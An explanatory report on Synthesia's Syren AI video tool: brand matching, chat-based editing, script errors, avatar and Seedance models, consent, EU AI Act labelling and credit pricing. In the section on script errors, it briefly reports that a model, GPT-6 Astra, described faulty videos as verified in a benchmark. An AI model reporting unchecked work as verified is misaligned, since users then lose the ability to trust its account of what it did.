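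If a brand has no motion rules, a reviewer can only check that nothing in the video conflicts with the rest of the brand, as a bouncing logo would for a funeral director. Syren still has to choose how things move. If it uses similar defaults for every customer, two companies could get videos that differ only in colours and logo. Each video would follow its own company's brand guidelines, but viewers who saw both might recognise the style as Syren's before they recognised either company.

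A company can avoid this by writing a few rules and putting them in every prompt, for instance that headings take 0.4 seconds to appear and shots last four to six seconds. It can then check the result against them. No one has tested how reliably Syren follows such numbers.

### A sample video from another company

Synthesia's invitation to use "any video you love" is in tension with its instruction that users make sure they have the rights to anything they upload, such as images, footage or logos. The video will often belong to somebody else. For example, a small firm may paste in the YouTube link to a famous advertisement it admires.

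Whether the firm may borrow from a video depends on which parts Syren copies. In most countries, copyright protects footage, music and artwork, but not the general idea of short shots and quick cuts. A video that has the same rhythm but uses the firm's own pictures is therefore much safer than one with a lookalike mascot. Some companies add their own restrictions. Lenovo's *Toolkits and resources* page, for example, forbids using its brand assets to train AI models. Showing Syren one video as an example is not training in the usual sense, so the rule may not cover it, and a careful user would ask Lenovo.

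The result may also be a poor match for the firm's own brand. If the sample has yellow titles and the Brand Kit has blue ones, Syren can follow only one, and Synthesia lists what Syren uses from a kit without giving an order of priority. It is sensible to take the look from the kit and the pacing from the sample, and users can ask for that explicitly.

Sometimes another company's brand belongs in the video, as a sales representative might want the customer's logo next to their own. Synthesia lets users fetch outside logos through Brandfetch even when administrators enforce a Brand Kit. A checker that rejected every unfamiliar logo would wrongly reject these videos.

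### Brand colours that nobody can read

A brand whose main colour is bright yellow has a problem with white backgrounds. The World Wide Web Consortium's accessibility guidelines measure the contrast between two colours as

(*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05)

where *L*₁ is the brightness of the lighter colour and *L*₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Pure yellow has a brightness of about 0.93. Yellow text on white therefore has a contrast of 1.05/0.98, or about 1.1, while the guidelines ask for at least 4.5 for ordinary text and 3 for large text. On black, the same yellow reaches 19.6.

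Yellow and white can both be approved colours, so a check of individual colours would pass a yellow title on a white background, even though it is hard to read. Brand rules therefore need to cover pairs of colours. A full palette of 120 colours has 7,140 possible pairs, too many to review by hand.

Synthesia's themes are a sensible answer to this. Each theme gives four colours a role: text and icons, background, accent, and secondary accent. The software chooses combinations using contrast rules and displays a warning if someone overrides them with a bad pair, but the theme can still be saved. Because the warning appears while the kit is being set up, it cannot cover problems that arise later in a video. White text with good contrast against a dark blue background may become unreadable when a bright cloud drifts behind it in generated footage, so a reviewer has to check the title at the point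 where the contrast is lowest.

### Distorted logos in generated footage

In a code-written scene, the renderer can place the logo file directly in the picture, which preserves its exact shape. A video model asked for a nurse holding a branded mug has to draw the logo itself. Even if the colours are perfect throughout, it may misspell the name, or get it right at first and then change a letter as the mug turns.

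This case is hard to check automatically because a logo on a real mug also looks curved and narrow from the side, so software that compares pixels with the original file would reject a correct picture. Filament's ban on stretching cannot apply literally here either. A better test reads the letters in every frame and checks whether the logo's parts are arranged correctly after adjusting for the viewing angle. A shot with even one wrong letter should fail.

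Synthesia says that a Brand Kit supplies colours and fonts for clips generated in Studio, but does not mention the logo. It is unknown whether Syren's cinematic mode handles logos any better. For a shot of a branded mug, for example, the safest approach is to ask for a plain mug and have Syren place the logo in a corner of the picture, because that logo comes from the file.

### Measuring the match

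Researchers often measure how similar images are in style with a neural network that turns each image into a long list of numbers. Images that look alike get similar lists, and the software calculates a score from the angle between two lists. This method can detect an illustration style that no colour code captures, but it also gives high scores too easily. Two banks that both use flat blue drawings may score highly against each other, and a single wrong letter in a logo hardly changes the score.

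Such a score therefore needs a comparison. If a new video is no closer to the company's approved videos than a competitor's video is, the score isn't evidence that it matches the brand. Logos, fonts and contrast are better treated as pass or fail, as *VibeVideoBench* did with its core requirements, because a company is unlikely to accept a video with even one wrong logo. People should also check the layout, since viewers of the *Code2Video* lessons noticed faults that the AI judge missed.

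Synthesia has published no measurements of this kind for Syren, but a customer could test the pacing claim. The customer would first measure the median shot length in a few approved videos, then have Syren make ten short videos from the same prompt, five with an approved video attached and five without. Several attempts are necessary because results vary. For example, Synthesia warns that its motion graphics may differ between generations even with the same prompt and style.

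If the sample makes no difference, the five videos made with it should be no closer to the approved pace than the other five. There are 252 ways to choose five videos out of ten, so the chance that those five would all come closest by luck is 1 in 252, or about 0.4%. The same test works for how long a heading moves. Running it with a Brand Kit instead of the sample video would show whether the kit affects anything beyond the look.

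## Directing and correcting a video by chat

Suppose a chemical warehouse needs a two-minute safety briefing about leaking drums. Its existing written procedure, about 2,400 words long, requires anyone who notices a leak to leave the area and then call 4400. Nobody may pour water on the leak, because the chemical reacts with water, and only trained staff wearing respirators may go back in to seal the drum. The warehouse is fictional, but its staff use only Syren controls that Synthesia has announced.

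### From the prompt to a first draft

The user attaches the procedure and types a prompt. At 150 words a minute, a two-minute narration holds about 300 words, an eighth of the procedure. If the prompt is only "Make a two-minute video about leaking drums from this document", Syren decides which parts to include. A more careful user lists the rules that the video must contain and asks Syren not to add advice from elsewhere. Synthesia tells users of Assistant, its other chat tool, to state the topic, audience and goal, which is probably good advice for Syren too.

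If the prompt is short, Syren uses Moodboards to offer three directions before building the video. Each comes with a preview image, a short description, a music sample and the avatars it would use, according to the release notes copied by Releasebot. The first is usually what Syren would have made without Moodboards. The previews do not include the script, so a user who picks a direction approves the video's look and sound but not its wording. The user can also choose a recommended presenter after hearing the voice, or describe a new presenter for Syren to create.

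Syren then writes the script and builds the scenes. The user doesn't have to confirm a plan for a video this short, so they may not see the wording until the first draft of the briefing. The user can ask in the prompt to see the script first, but Synthesia does not promise that Syren will wait for an answer.

### Correcting the draft

Users can change the script, visuals, voice and avatar in the chat, according to Synthesia's *Free PowerPoint to video converter*. They can also select an element on the picture and move it, retype it or give an instruction about it. On 30 October, Synthesia added a way to draw on the video.

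Suppose the presenter in the first draft talks too fast, the phone number on the screen is 4040, and a heading covers the picture of a respirator. The user has to describe the speed in words, because no single frame shows it.

Retyping the phone number on the screen is the quickest fix and doesn't rely on Syren to interpret a request. But the narration also includes the number, and Synthesia has not explained whether retyping it on the screen changes what the presenter says. If it doesn't, viewers would see 4400 and hear 4040. Asking Syren in the chat to change the number everywhere, then listening to the result, is safer.

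To change a heading, the user can circle it on the frame, write what should change, mark up any other frames that need work, and send all the edits to Syren in one message. The circle shows which heading the user means when "Move the heading" could refer to several. Synthesia says fewer changes come back wrong as a result, which is plausible, but it gives no figures. Fewer rounds of edits may also use fewer credits.

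Luma AI, which develops video models, has a similar tool. Luma's *What is Visual Annotation?* recommends placing short written commands on or near the area that should change. Luma's software then generates a video from the marked frame. In a scene written as code, Syren could instead find the element under a drawn circle and change only that element's code, but Synthesia has not said how it uses the drawings.

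A drawing on a frame marks a place but doesn't show how much of the video the edit applies to. If the user circles the heading at 42 seconds and writes "smaller", Syren has to infer whether the user means that heading or all of them. Several edits in one message can also conflict. If the user asks for a bigger phone number on one frame and, on another, for the respirator to move into the space next to it, the two could overlap even if Syren carries out both requests correctly.

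The user should therefore watch the whole video again after each round. Synthesia promises that when users adjust the colours, numbers or font size of a motion graphic by hand in Studio, the rest of the graphic stays exactly as it was, but it has made no such promise about Syren's edits. Downloading each draft before asking for changes at least lets the user compare it with the next one.

### Remixing a finished video

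The "Remix it" button, also new on 30 October, appears on finished Synthesia videos, including those from Studio. It lets Syren remake the video, sum up its key points or cut a short vertical version. The warehouse might want a 30-second vertical version for staff to watch on their phones.

A good vertical version of the briefing needs a new layout, because cropping would cut most headings off at both ends. A landscape video is usually 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, so a vertical strip with the proportions of a phone screen would keep only 608 pixels of the width, less than a third. A new layout is easier to make if the headings and pictures are separate elements in a program.

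The narration also has to shrink to about 75 words, or 3% of the original procedure. If Syren works only from the finished briefing, it cannot restore a rule the briefing left out, and it may repeat any mistakes in it. When the procedure changes, the warehouse should start again from the new document rather than remix last year's video.

### Working from Claude or ChatGPT

A chatbot can write a script for the briefing, but it needs a connector to request the video. Anthropic's *Claude for creative work* says connectors give Claude direct access to other platforms and tools. Anthropic's *Connect Claude to your favorite apps* explains that they run on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI systems to other software.

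The company behind the connector gives the chatbot a list of tools the chatbot can ask it to run. The list in Anthropic's *Riverside*, the directory entry for a video and podcast editor, includes tools for cutting out a stretch of time, adding text to the picture and comparing two revisions. A user first clicks "Connect" and logs in, according to Anthropic's *Discover tools that work with Claude*. When the user asks for a cut, Claude picks the matching tool, fills in the start and end times, and sends the request to Riverside, whose software does the editing.

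Synthesia's connector works similarly. Claude passes on the request, Syren makes the video, and the user can watch it in the chat. Users have been able to edit Syren videos this way since mid-October. On 6 November, Synthesia added file uploads from both Claude and ChatGPT, so the warehouse could attach its procedure instead of describing it. Synthesia announced the Claude connector on 18 November and mentioned documents, decks and spreadsheets as possible material. HeyGen offers something similar for HyperFrames, with "make the title 2x bigger" as an example edit.

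Working from a chatbot is convenient for people who already draft their texts there, but it puts a second AI system between the user and the video. Claude may rephrase a request before sending it and could drop an instruction such as "keep the wording of rule four". The procedure document also passes through Anthropic's or OpenAI's service before it reaches Synthesia's, which may break a company's rules on confidential documents. Synthesia mentions only typed requests for editing from the chatbots, so a user who wants to draw on a frame probably has to open the video in Synthesia.

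### Assistant and Studio

The warehouse could also make its briefing with Assistant, which builds editable scenes in Studio, or build the scenes there by hand.

| | Syren | Assistant | Studio by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | A complete video | An outline, then editable scenes | The scenes the user builds |
| Changing one heading | Ask, draw, or select it | Ask, or edit it in Studio | Edit it directly |
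| Changing the pace | Ask | Choose one of two styles, or ask | Adjust each scene |
| Using an approved script | Ask, with no guarantee | Import it word for word | Paste it in |

Assistant involves the user earlier. If its outline leaves out the warning about water, the user can add it before Assistant makes any scenes. Synthesia also lets the user choose between "Dynamic" delivery, with short scenes and frequent cuts, and "Presentation", with longer, denser scenes. This controls pacing only roughly, but the user can at least see the options.

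Assistant cannot edit every type of element. When it rewrites a script, it may move the markers that start an animation on a particular word. The picture of the respirator might then appear while the presenter talks about the phone number, and the user would have to put the marker back by hand.

In Studio, the user sets these markers directly, along with the position of every element, the music and the transitions. Users can also let a colleague comment without editing, so the warehouse's safety officer could point out the incorrect phone number without accidentally changing the video. Studio saves a restorable copy of the project every 30 minutes and whenever someone generates the video. A Studio video can also contain buttons that lead to different scenes, so it could ask viewers what they would do first and then show them the consequences. All this takes more work, and a user without design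 skills may still end up with the bullet points that Synthesia was trying to replace.

Users have to choose between the two approaches early. When they import a PowerPoint deck, Synthesia recommends "Redesign with Syren", but suggests "Keep my slides" to anyone who wants to edit the video element by element. Remix can later turn a Studio video into a Syren video, but Synthesia has not announced a way to turn a Syren video into editable Studio scenes.

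### When the script misstates the document

Letting Syren write the script saves the most work and carries the most risk. The following mistakes are invented, but a language model could make any of them when it shortens the warehouse's procedure:

| The procedure | The script | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only trained staff wearing respirators may seal the drum. | "Put on a respirator and seal the drum." | Untrained staff now think they should do it |
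| Leave the area, then call 4400. | "Call 4400, then leave the area." | The order is reversed |
| Never pour water on the leak. | Nothing | The warning is missing |
| Nothing about ventilation | "Open the windows." | The advice is made up |

All of these lines sound reasonable, and the presenter would deliver them as confidently as the correct ones. A new employee who has never read the procedure could not spot the mistakes.

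A reviewer who compares each line of the script with the procedure will find the reversed order and the advice about windows, but not the missing warning about water, because the script has no line about it to compare. To find that, the reviewer also has to check that each important rule in the procedure appears in the script. For a 300-word script, both checks together might take 15 minutes, still much less than making the video by hand.

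Even a low error rate adds up over a whole script. Suppose the script makes 30 factual statements, each with a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 30 are right is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so roughly one briefing in four would contain a mistake. At 99.9% per statement, about one briefing in 34 would.

Synthesia has not published an error rate for Syren's scripts or named the language model that writes them, so nobody can look up how well that model summarises documents in other tests. Asking Syren whether its script is accurate is a weak check, given that GPT-6 Astra described faulty videos as verified in *VibeVideoBench*.

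The surest way to avoid these mistakes is for a person to write and approve the script. Assistant can import the script and, according to Synthesia, "uses it exactly as written". The user pastes in the text and presses Shift+Enter twice to start a new scene.

Uploading a script instead of pasting it may change its wording. Synthesia still offers its older AI Video Assistant, which writes a new script from any uploaded file, even if the file already contains a finished one. An earlier Synthesia help article said users of the newer Assistant could paste or upload a script to keep its wording, but the current instructions for word-for-word import mention only pasting.

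Synthesia describes this import for Assistant but not for Syren. In a release note that Releasebot copied in early October, Synthesia invited Claude and ChatGPT users to "paste an exact script", but the note predates Syren and covered videos in a chosen style or template. Synthesia also advertises turning a deck's speaker notes into narration, but when it explains each of the two ways to convert a deck, it mentions the notes only under "Keep my slides".

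Syren may well keep to an approved script if the user pastes it into the prompt and asks for no changes. To check, the warehouse can transcribe the finished video and use ordinary software to highlight every word that differs from the approved text, though some differences will be errors in the transcript.

An exact script does not guarantee an accurate video. Syren could draw a diagram with the steps in the wrong order while the presenter reads them correctly. The voice can also introduce mistakes. Since October, Synthesia's stock voices have read dates according to their type of English, so "03/04/2025" becomes "the third of April" in British English and "March fourth" in American English. If a British warehouse picks an American voice, the presenter could announce a fire drill for the wrong day. Writing "3 April" in the script prevents this.

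## Avatars and generated footage in Syren videos

Neural networks, rather than code, produce the faces in Syren videos and the scenes that look filmed. Synthesia's own Express models animate its stock presenters, and ByteDance's Seedance makes the lifelike scenes in cinematic mode.

### How Express-2 makes a presenter speak

The fullest public description of the avatar technology covers Express-2, an earlier generation. Synthesia presented it in September 2025, according to FutureCIO's *Synthesia introduces new video and voice engine for AI avatars* (2025). Syren videos can still use Express-2 stock avatars as presenters, as well as Express-3 ones, according to release notes copied by Releasebot.

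A speech model called Express-Voice first turns the script into audio. As Synthesia describes the system, three more models then produce the picture:

1. Express-Animate generates several possible performances from the audio. These consist only of movements and do not yet show a particular person.
2. Express-Eval scores how well each performance fits the audio and selects the best.
3. Express-Render turns the selected movements into video of the chosen avatar.

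Synthesia separated movement from appearance because training one model to do everything takes more data and computing power. It also found that a model trained only on human movement produced richer gestures.

Express-Eval compares lists of numbers, as the style scores for images do, with one list *a* for the audio and another *m* for the movements. Its training on matching recordings teaches it to give similar lists to speech and gestures that belong together. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

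score = (*a* · *m*) / (|*a*| |*m*|)

Suppose the audio gives the list (3, 4) and three performances give (4, 3), (5, 0) and (4, −3) (real lists contain many more numbers). As vectors, all four have length 5, so the scores are 24/25, 15/25 and 0/25, or 0.96, 0.6 and 0. Express-Eval would select the first performance.

Synthesia also used Express-Eval to compare versions of Express-Animate during development. This saves work, but a fault that Express-Eval cannot detect could survive both the model's development and the selection of the final performance.

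Express-Render is a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in steps. Each step requires a pass through a large network, and the original version was too slow for customers. Synthesia therefore trained a faster, distilled version that needs only two steps. The company has not said how many steps the original took.

Even then, Express-Render took about eight minutes to make one minute of 1080p video at 30 frames a second, so it rendered about four frames a second. At that rate, a presenter who is on screen for the whole two-minute warehouse briefing would take about 16 minutes to render in one piece. If the presenter appears only for the first and last 15 seconds, rendering would take about four minutes.

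In long videos, small errors can also build up until the presenter looks like somebody else, which Synthesia calls identity drift. Express-Render receives reference pictures of the avatar together with the noisy video, and Synthesia says it can generate videos of any length without drift.

The best published evidence on the avatars concerns their voices. Speech Technology's *Synthesia Releases Express-2 Models* describes a blind test in which 100 native English speakers judged voices in 17 accents. They rated Express-Voice highest for matching the original speaker's identity, rhythm and accent. The result is weak evidence of how well Synthesia clones voices in the dozens of other languages it supports.

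### What is known of Express-3

Synthesia (2026) launched Express-3 on 15 July, three months before Syren. The earlier Express-2 generated movements only from the sound of the voice. Express-3's avatars adapt their expression to the script and can look happy, serious, neutral or friendly. For the warehouse, this could prevent a presenter from smiling during a warning about chemicals.

Synthesia also promises sharper faces, better lip sync and rendering up to twice as fast. If the comparison is with the published figure for Express-2, a minute of video would take at least four minutes to render. That would be too slow for Synthesia's Interactive Avatar API, which offers Express-3 cartoon and character avatars for real-time conversations on websites and so has to make each minute of video in a minute or less.

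Synthesia does not describe the architecture of Express-3 in its announcements, so it is unclear whether the model has the same three parts as Express-2. The evidence for its quality is also limited. Synthesia says Express-3 was the first model to beat Express-2 in internal head-to-head tests of avatars, but it does not give the scores or the number of judges.

According to Synthesia's *Meet Express-3, our most lifelike avatar yet*, Express-3 is replacing Express-2 across the platform. The replacement is gradual, so a customer who wants the newest model in a Syren video should check the chosen avatar's generation.

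### Personal Avatars in Syren

Since 29 October, users have been able to appear in Syren videos as their own Personal Avatar, with narration in their cloned voice. The warehouse's safety officer could present the briefing this way without being filmed again.

Synthesia's *Create an Avatar* describes two ways to make an avatar. The recommended method needs a single photo, and the avatar is usually ready within minutes. The older method uses one to five minutes of video and takes about a day.

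An avatar made from a photo looks like the person but does not move like them, because a photo doesn't show how they gesture. The model instead generates neutral body language to suit the script, which colleagues who know the person well may find slightly odd. An avatar made from video loops the recorded footage, so it repeats the person's real gestures, but these do not necessarily fit what the avatar is saying.

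For photo avatars, Synthesia recommends a picture with visible teeth, which helps the software estimate the shape of the mouth. It also says the lips look best when the avatar is close to the camera. Recording a voice sample is optional, but without one the avatar speaks in a stock voice instead of the cloned voice that Synthesia advertises for Syren.

The documentation says photo avatars use Express-2 technology. Synthesia's announcement for Syren does not specify which kinds of Personal Avatar it accepts.

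### Presenters who move and talk to each other

On 3 November, Synthesia announced that presenters in Syren could interact with their surroundings while speaking, and that two of them could hold a conversation in one shot. It did not name the model that does this.

Express-2, as published, could not by itself make a presenter reach for a respirator on a shelf to their left. It generates movement only from audio, which doesn't indicate where the shelf is. Conversation is also difficult, because the listener makes no sound but still has to look at the speaker and react at the right moments. Synthesia must therefore use an extended avatar model, a general video model, or both.

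This feature could make a training video more useful. One presenter could play a new employee who wants to seal the drum, and the other could explain why only trained staff should do it. But a video that shows hands and objects can be wrong even when its script is correct. If the presenter puts the respirator on with the strap in the wrong place, viewers may copy the mistake.

### Cinematic mode

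Cinematic mode followed on 10 November. Synthesia tells users to choose this mode when Syren suggests it, and Seedance then builds the scenes. Synthesia lists Seedance 2.5 among Syren's "premium video models", which are available only on paid plans.

*Seedance 2.5* (2026), a guide from Scenario, which also offers the model, describes what Seedance can do outside Syren. The model makes clips of 4 to 30 seconds at up to 1080p from text, a first frame, or reference images and videos. It can also edit or extend existing clips and generate matching sound.

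For the warehouse, cinematic mode could show liquid spreading across a concrete floor under a drum in a poorly lit storage room. Employees might recognise a real leak more quickly after seeing this than after seeing a diagram.

A two-minute briefing made entirely this way would need at least four clips of the maximum length, or 15 of the eight-second clips that Synthesia's AI Playground produces. Syren presumably plans and joins the clips, and may combine them with scenes written as code. Synthesia has not explained how Syren divides the work.

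Seedance may be available in Syren even if an enterprise administrator has never turned it on. Synthesia's *Workspace settings* lists a Seedance switch that is off by default, but describes it as controlling the models in the media generator and doesn't mention Syren. A company that handles confidential material should ask what Synthesia sends to ByteDance when someone uses cinematic mode.

### What control the user loses

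The user directs a generated scene with words and examples because there is no program to edit. If the prompt asks for a worker who notices a leaking drum, steps back and leaves, Seedance might show the worker bending down to touch the puddle first. Comparing the script with the written procedure would not reveal this mistake, because it appears only in the footage.

In Synthesia's AI Playground, users can upload images to set the exact first frame of a Seedance clip, the last frame, or both. The warehouse could supply a photo of the drum and another of the exit. The model would still generate everything in between, so the clip could show the worker walking through the chemical on the way out. Synthesia describes these controls for the Playground but not for Syren.

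Keeping several clips consistent is another problem. The worker may have a yellow jacket in one clip and an orange one in the next. Reference pictures can help. The older Seedance 2.0 accepts up to 12 reference files for characters, style, motion, composition and sound, according to Adobe's *Generate videos with Seedance* (2026). With enough references, the jacket may stay yellow, but the code does not guarantee that it will.

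Seedance 2.5 can edit an existing clip, which makes corrections easier than with models that could only generate a new one. A user could in principle ask for gloves on the worker's hands and keep most of the scene. It is not known whether Syren uses this editing function.

Generated sound also needs checking. If Seedance adds an alarm that sounds nothing like the one in the warehouse, employees could learn to listen for the wrong signal. One sensible approach is to use generated footage to show what a leak looks like and scenes written in code to show the steps employees have to follow.

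### Whose face it is

To enforce its consent rule, Synthesia requires anyone making a Personal Avatar to record a consent video live rather than upload one. The person in the video must be the same person shown in the photo or footage. Synthesia says it uses biometric controls to prevent non-consensual deepfakes.

Requiring the person to appear on camera is a much stronger safeguard than a tick box. A colleague who finds the safety officer's picture on the company website could not make an avatar from it unless the officer also appeared on camera. Someone might still try to get past the check with a live face-swapping program, and Synthesia has published no figures on how often such attempts succeed.

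The consent video covers the creation of the avatar, which the owner can then share with individual colleagues or the whole workspace. The documentation describes no step in which the owner approves each script. A safety officer who consented to an avatar could therefore find later that a colleague had used it to announce a new overtime policy. A company can prevent this by agreeing in writing who may use the avatar and for what.

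On Enterprise plans, an employee can ask a colleague to create an avatar on the company's account. If the colleague later opens a Synthesia account with the same email address, the avatar moves to that account and the company loses access to it. This protects the person whose face it is, but the company may be unable to update its training videos with the same presenter.

The protection is less clear outside Personal Avatars. The Playground accepts an uploaded picture as the first frame of a Seedance clip, and its documentation does not mention a consent recording for people in that picture. Syren can also create a presenter from a written description, and a user could describe a celebrity. Synthesia's general ban on clones formally covers both cases, and other filters may block them in practice, but neither process appears to include the live consent video.

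### What an avatar may say

Even when a person has consented to an avatar, Synthesia limits what others can make it say. It moderates all videos and checks material before generating them. According to Synthesia's *Custom AI Avatars*, both people and AI systems do the checking. In 2024, GZERO Media described the content standards as strict and cited profanity as an example of prohibited content.

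The rules depend partly on whose face the avatar has. Stock avatars are based on actors, who have an interest in not appearing to endorse products they don't know. Synthesia's *Synthetic Avatars* covers custom presenters that do not depict real people. Customers can use these in paid advertisements and for some sensitive subjects that are restricted for stock avatars, such as banking scams and legal services, but should not present them as real people.

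In November 2025, Synthesia introduced customisable stock avatars that could perform actions, and announced that it would review their videos under the same looser rules as videos with customers' own avatars. It is unclear which rules apply to a presenter that Syren creates from a description. Those rules may determine whether a bank, for example, can publish a video warning its customers about fraud.

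Consent checks cannot stop someone from using a stock avatar to present propaganda. In February 2023, the research company Graphika reported that a pro-Chinese influence campaign had used Synthesia avatars as newsreaders on an invented channel called Wolf News. Because the avatars were stock presenters, only moderating the script could have prevented the videos.

The case is almost four years old and predates the Express models described here, so it is poor evidence of how well the current system works. Synthesia says it regularly tests its safeguards by having people attack them, but it gives no results. No outside test of moderation in Syren seems to exist.

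Syren videos are also harder to moderate than videos with one speaker and a script, because a harmless sentence can accompany a misleading chart or a generated scene of an event that never happened. Checking only the narration would miss both. Synthesia does not describe how it checks the visuals that Syren adds.

### Copyright complaints about Seedance

Film studios objected to Seedance soon after version 2.0 appeared in February 2026 and users began sharing clips of famous actors and characters. The Motion Picture Association, which represents major US studios, accused ByteDance of using copyrighted works without permission on a massive scale. Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter. ByteDance said it would strengthen its safeguards.

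Neither a cease-and-desist letter nor a promise of better safeguards settles whether ByteDance was entitled to train on the films. These objections also came before Seedance 2.5, the version Synthesia now lists for Syren. If a court or a settlement forced ByteDance to withdraw the model, Synthesia could replace it with another, but customers might not be able to make new scenes that match their old ones.

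For a Syren customer, the more immediate risk is that a generated scene resembles something protected. The warehouse might ask for a friendly robot that explains the rules and get one that closely resembles a robot from a film. The warehouse would be the publisher of that video, even if ByteDance's training caused the resemblance.

Synthesia's terms do not obviously help a user whose generated footage resembles an existing character. On the page for its Assistant, Synthesia has users confirm that they hold the necessary rights to content they upload or generate. Rights to generated content are difficult to confirm, because a user cannot know every character that a generated robot, for example, might resemble. It is safest to leave the names of films, characters and artists out of the prompt, and to show the finished scene to a few colleagues who might recognise a likeness.

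### Who has to label a Syren video in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets the transparency rules for AI-generated content. DLA Piper (2026) counts four duties, two for providers and two for deployers. A provider develops an AI system or offers it under its own name, and a deployer uses the system in its work. Synthesia is the provider of Syren, and the warehouse that makes its briefing with Syren is a deployer and remains one when it writes prompts.

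The two most relevant duties are for the provider to mark AI-generated audio, images and video in a machine-readable form, and for the deployer to tell people when a video is a deepfake.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a July amendment, postponed the marking duty to 2 December, but Reed Smith's *Always read the label* explains that the delay covered only systems already on the market before 2 August. Syren came out on 9 October, so Synthesia most likely had to mark its videos from the first day. It might have argued that Syren was only a new feature of an older platform, but even then, new videos would have to be marked since 2 December.

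The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* lists source code as AI output that needs no marking, along with material used only inside a closed production process, such as film production, unless it is the final output. The program that Syren writes would therefore be exempt, but the video made from it would not. The Commission also foresees a narrow exemption for some output in business-to-business or industrial settings, but a finished training video for employees does not seem an obvious case.

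### How Synthesia marks videos

Synthesia uses C2PA, a standard for recording where a file came from. The record is signed, so software can detect tampering. Synthesia adds the record automatically on all plans, and its video player displays it as "Content Credentials". Viewers of a downloaded file see the record only if they open the file with a program that reads it.

Synthesia's *What does the EU AI Act Article 50 mean* says these signals fulfil the provider's marking duty. It says "relevant videos" will carry them but doesn't mention Syren, though there is no apparent reason to exclude Syren videos. A customer can test a downloaded Syren video with a free C2PA checker.

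Synthesia has signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on marking and labelling, and says it was among the first AI companies to do so. The Code may commit it to more than the Commission's official guidelines require. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), the guidelines allow a single marking technique if it is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, while the Code requires both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, a pattern hidden in the picture or sound itself.

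The difference matters when a video leaves the company. If an employee films the briefing off a screen and posts the recording, the new file contains no C2PA record, but a watermark in the pixels might survive. Synthesia's descriptions of its marking mention C2PA, but it is unclear whether Syren videos also carry a hidden watermark. People can remove, imitate or degrade both visible and invisible marks, according to a British government briefing cited in Reed Smith's *AI transparency in the UK and EU*.

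Synthesia makes this harder to follow by using the word "watermark" for two visible things, the logo on free videos and an optional AI label. They differ from each other and from the hidden kind:

| | Can viewers see it? | What it indicates | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesia logo | Yes | Which company's product made the video | On the free plan |
| C2PA record | Not in the picture | That AI generated or changed the video | Automatically |
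| "AI generated" label | Yes | That AI generated the video | When a user or administrator adds it |

The logo meets neither duty, because software cannot rely on it as a machine-readable mark and a viewer who has never heard of Synthesia would not learn from it that the presenter is artificial. Paying to remove the logo does not remove the C2PA record.

### When the customer has to tell viewers

The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated pictures, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The definition does not require intent to deceive, so an honest training video can legally be a deepfake.

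In the warehouse's briefing, an animated diagram or a cartoon presenter would probably need no visible disclosure, because nobody would take it for a recording. The safety officer's Personal Avatar would almost certainly need one, because it resembles a real person and employees could easily believe the officer had stood in front of a camera. A Seedance scene of a leaking drum is harder to judge. If it looks like the company's own storage room, employees may think the leak really happened there.

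The video software company cofenster argues that the duty also applies to videos kept inside the company. It gives the example of an artificial chief executive who explains a travel policy to 8,000 employees on the intranet. It adds that the assessment could change if the audience already knows a channel uses AI, which is a reason to tell employees openly. As a vendor, cofenster is not a neutral legal authority, but its reading fits the definition, which has no exception for internal videos.

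Synthesia leaves this disclosure to the customer. On Team and Enterprise plans, administrators can turn on a visible "AI generated" label that individual users cannot remove. It is off by default. Studio adds the label to each scene. In videos that do not pass through the editor, which seem to include Syren videos, the label is rendered into the picture.

Users on other plans can add a label from Studio's media panel, but a Syren video does not open in Studio as editable scenes. They can instead ask Syren in the chat to add a line such as "The presenter in this video is AI-generated". The line should be on screen when the presenter first appears, because the Act requires disclosure no later than a viewer's first exposure to the content. Small white text would be hard to read over a bright generated scene.

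A British warehouse with only British staff does not have the same duty, since UK law does not require such marks. If the warehouse also shows the briefing to employees in Rotterdam, the EU rules apply to that use, and making one labelled version for everyone is simpler than making two.

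## What a Syren video costs and what tests show

Synthesia charges for Syren in credits and has no price per video. Each subscription plan includes a certain number of credits, and Syren uses some of them for every video and every correction. Customers also spend these credits on Studio videos, dubbing and other AI features.

### Plans and limits

In late November 2026, Synthesia limited Syren videos on the free Basic plan to three minutes and put a watermark on them. Paid plans had no watermark and allowed up to 60 minutes. On 3 November, Synthesia still capped Syren videos at three minutes on every plan, including Enterprise. Basic users can share a video by link but cannot download it.

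For most customers, the credits run out long before a video reaches the maximum length. Synthesia says a one-minute Syren video typically uses 1,000 to 2,000 credits. The table applies that range to each plan at its monthly list price. It also counts the 500 free credits a month that Diaz-Gomes says every plan includes in the Synthesia help article *What are credits, and how do they work on self-serve plans?*

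| Plan | Price per month | Credits per month | Longest Syren video allowed | Syren video the credits typically cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Free | 500 | 3 minutes | 15 to 30 seconds |
| Starter | $19 | 1,750 | 60 minutes | 53 seconds to 1¾ minutes |
| Pro | $89 | 6,500 | 60 minutes | 3¼ to 6½ minutes |
| Team, one member | $99 | 6,500 | 60 minutes | 3¼ to 6½ minutes |
| Enterprise | Negotiated | Negotiated | 60 minutes | Depends on the contract |

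The last column assumes that long videos use as many credits per minute as short ones. For a limited time, Synthesia also gives each user extra credits that work only in Syren and expire after a month. Basic users get 1,000, which brings their first-month total to 45–90 seconds of video, well short of the three-minute limit.

An hour-long video would use 60,000 to 120,000 credits, more than the 48,500 in the largest monthly Pro plan. A customer who pays yearly for the standard Pro plan gets the year's 78,000 credits at the start, enough for one hour-long video at up to 1,300 credits a minute. Among the self-service plans, only the two largest Team plans could cover such a video with one month's credits. One has 90,500 credits a month, enough at up to about 1,500 credits a minute, and the other has 150,500, enough even at 2,000. Customers can also buy extra credits, which stay valid for 12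 months, whereas unused monthly credits expire.

### The price of a minute

The Pro plan costs $89 for 6,000 credits, or about 1.5 cents a credit, so a one-minute Syren video costs roughly $15 to $30. Including the 500 free credits, the range is $14 to $27. With annual billing, at $708 for 72,000 credits, the same video costs about $10 to $20.

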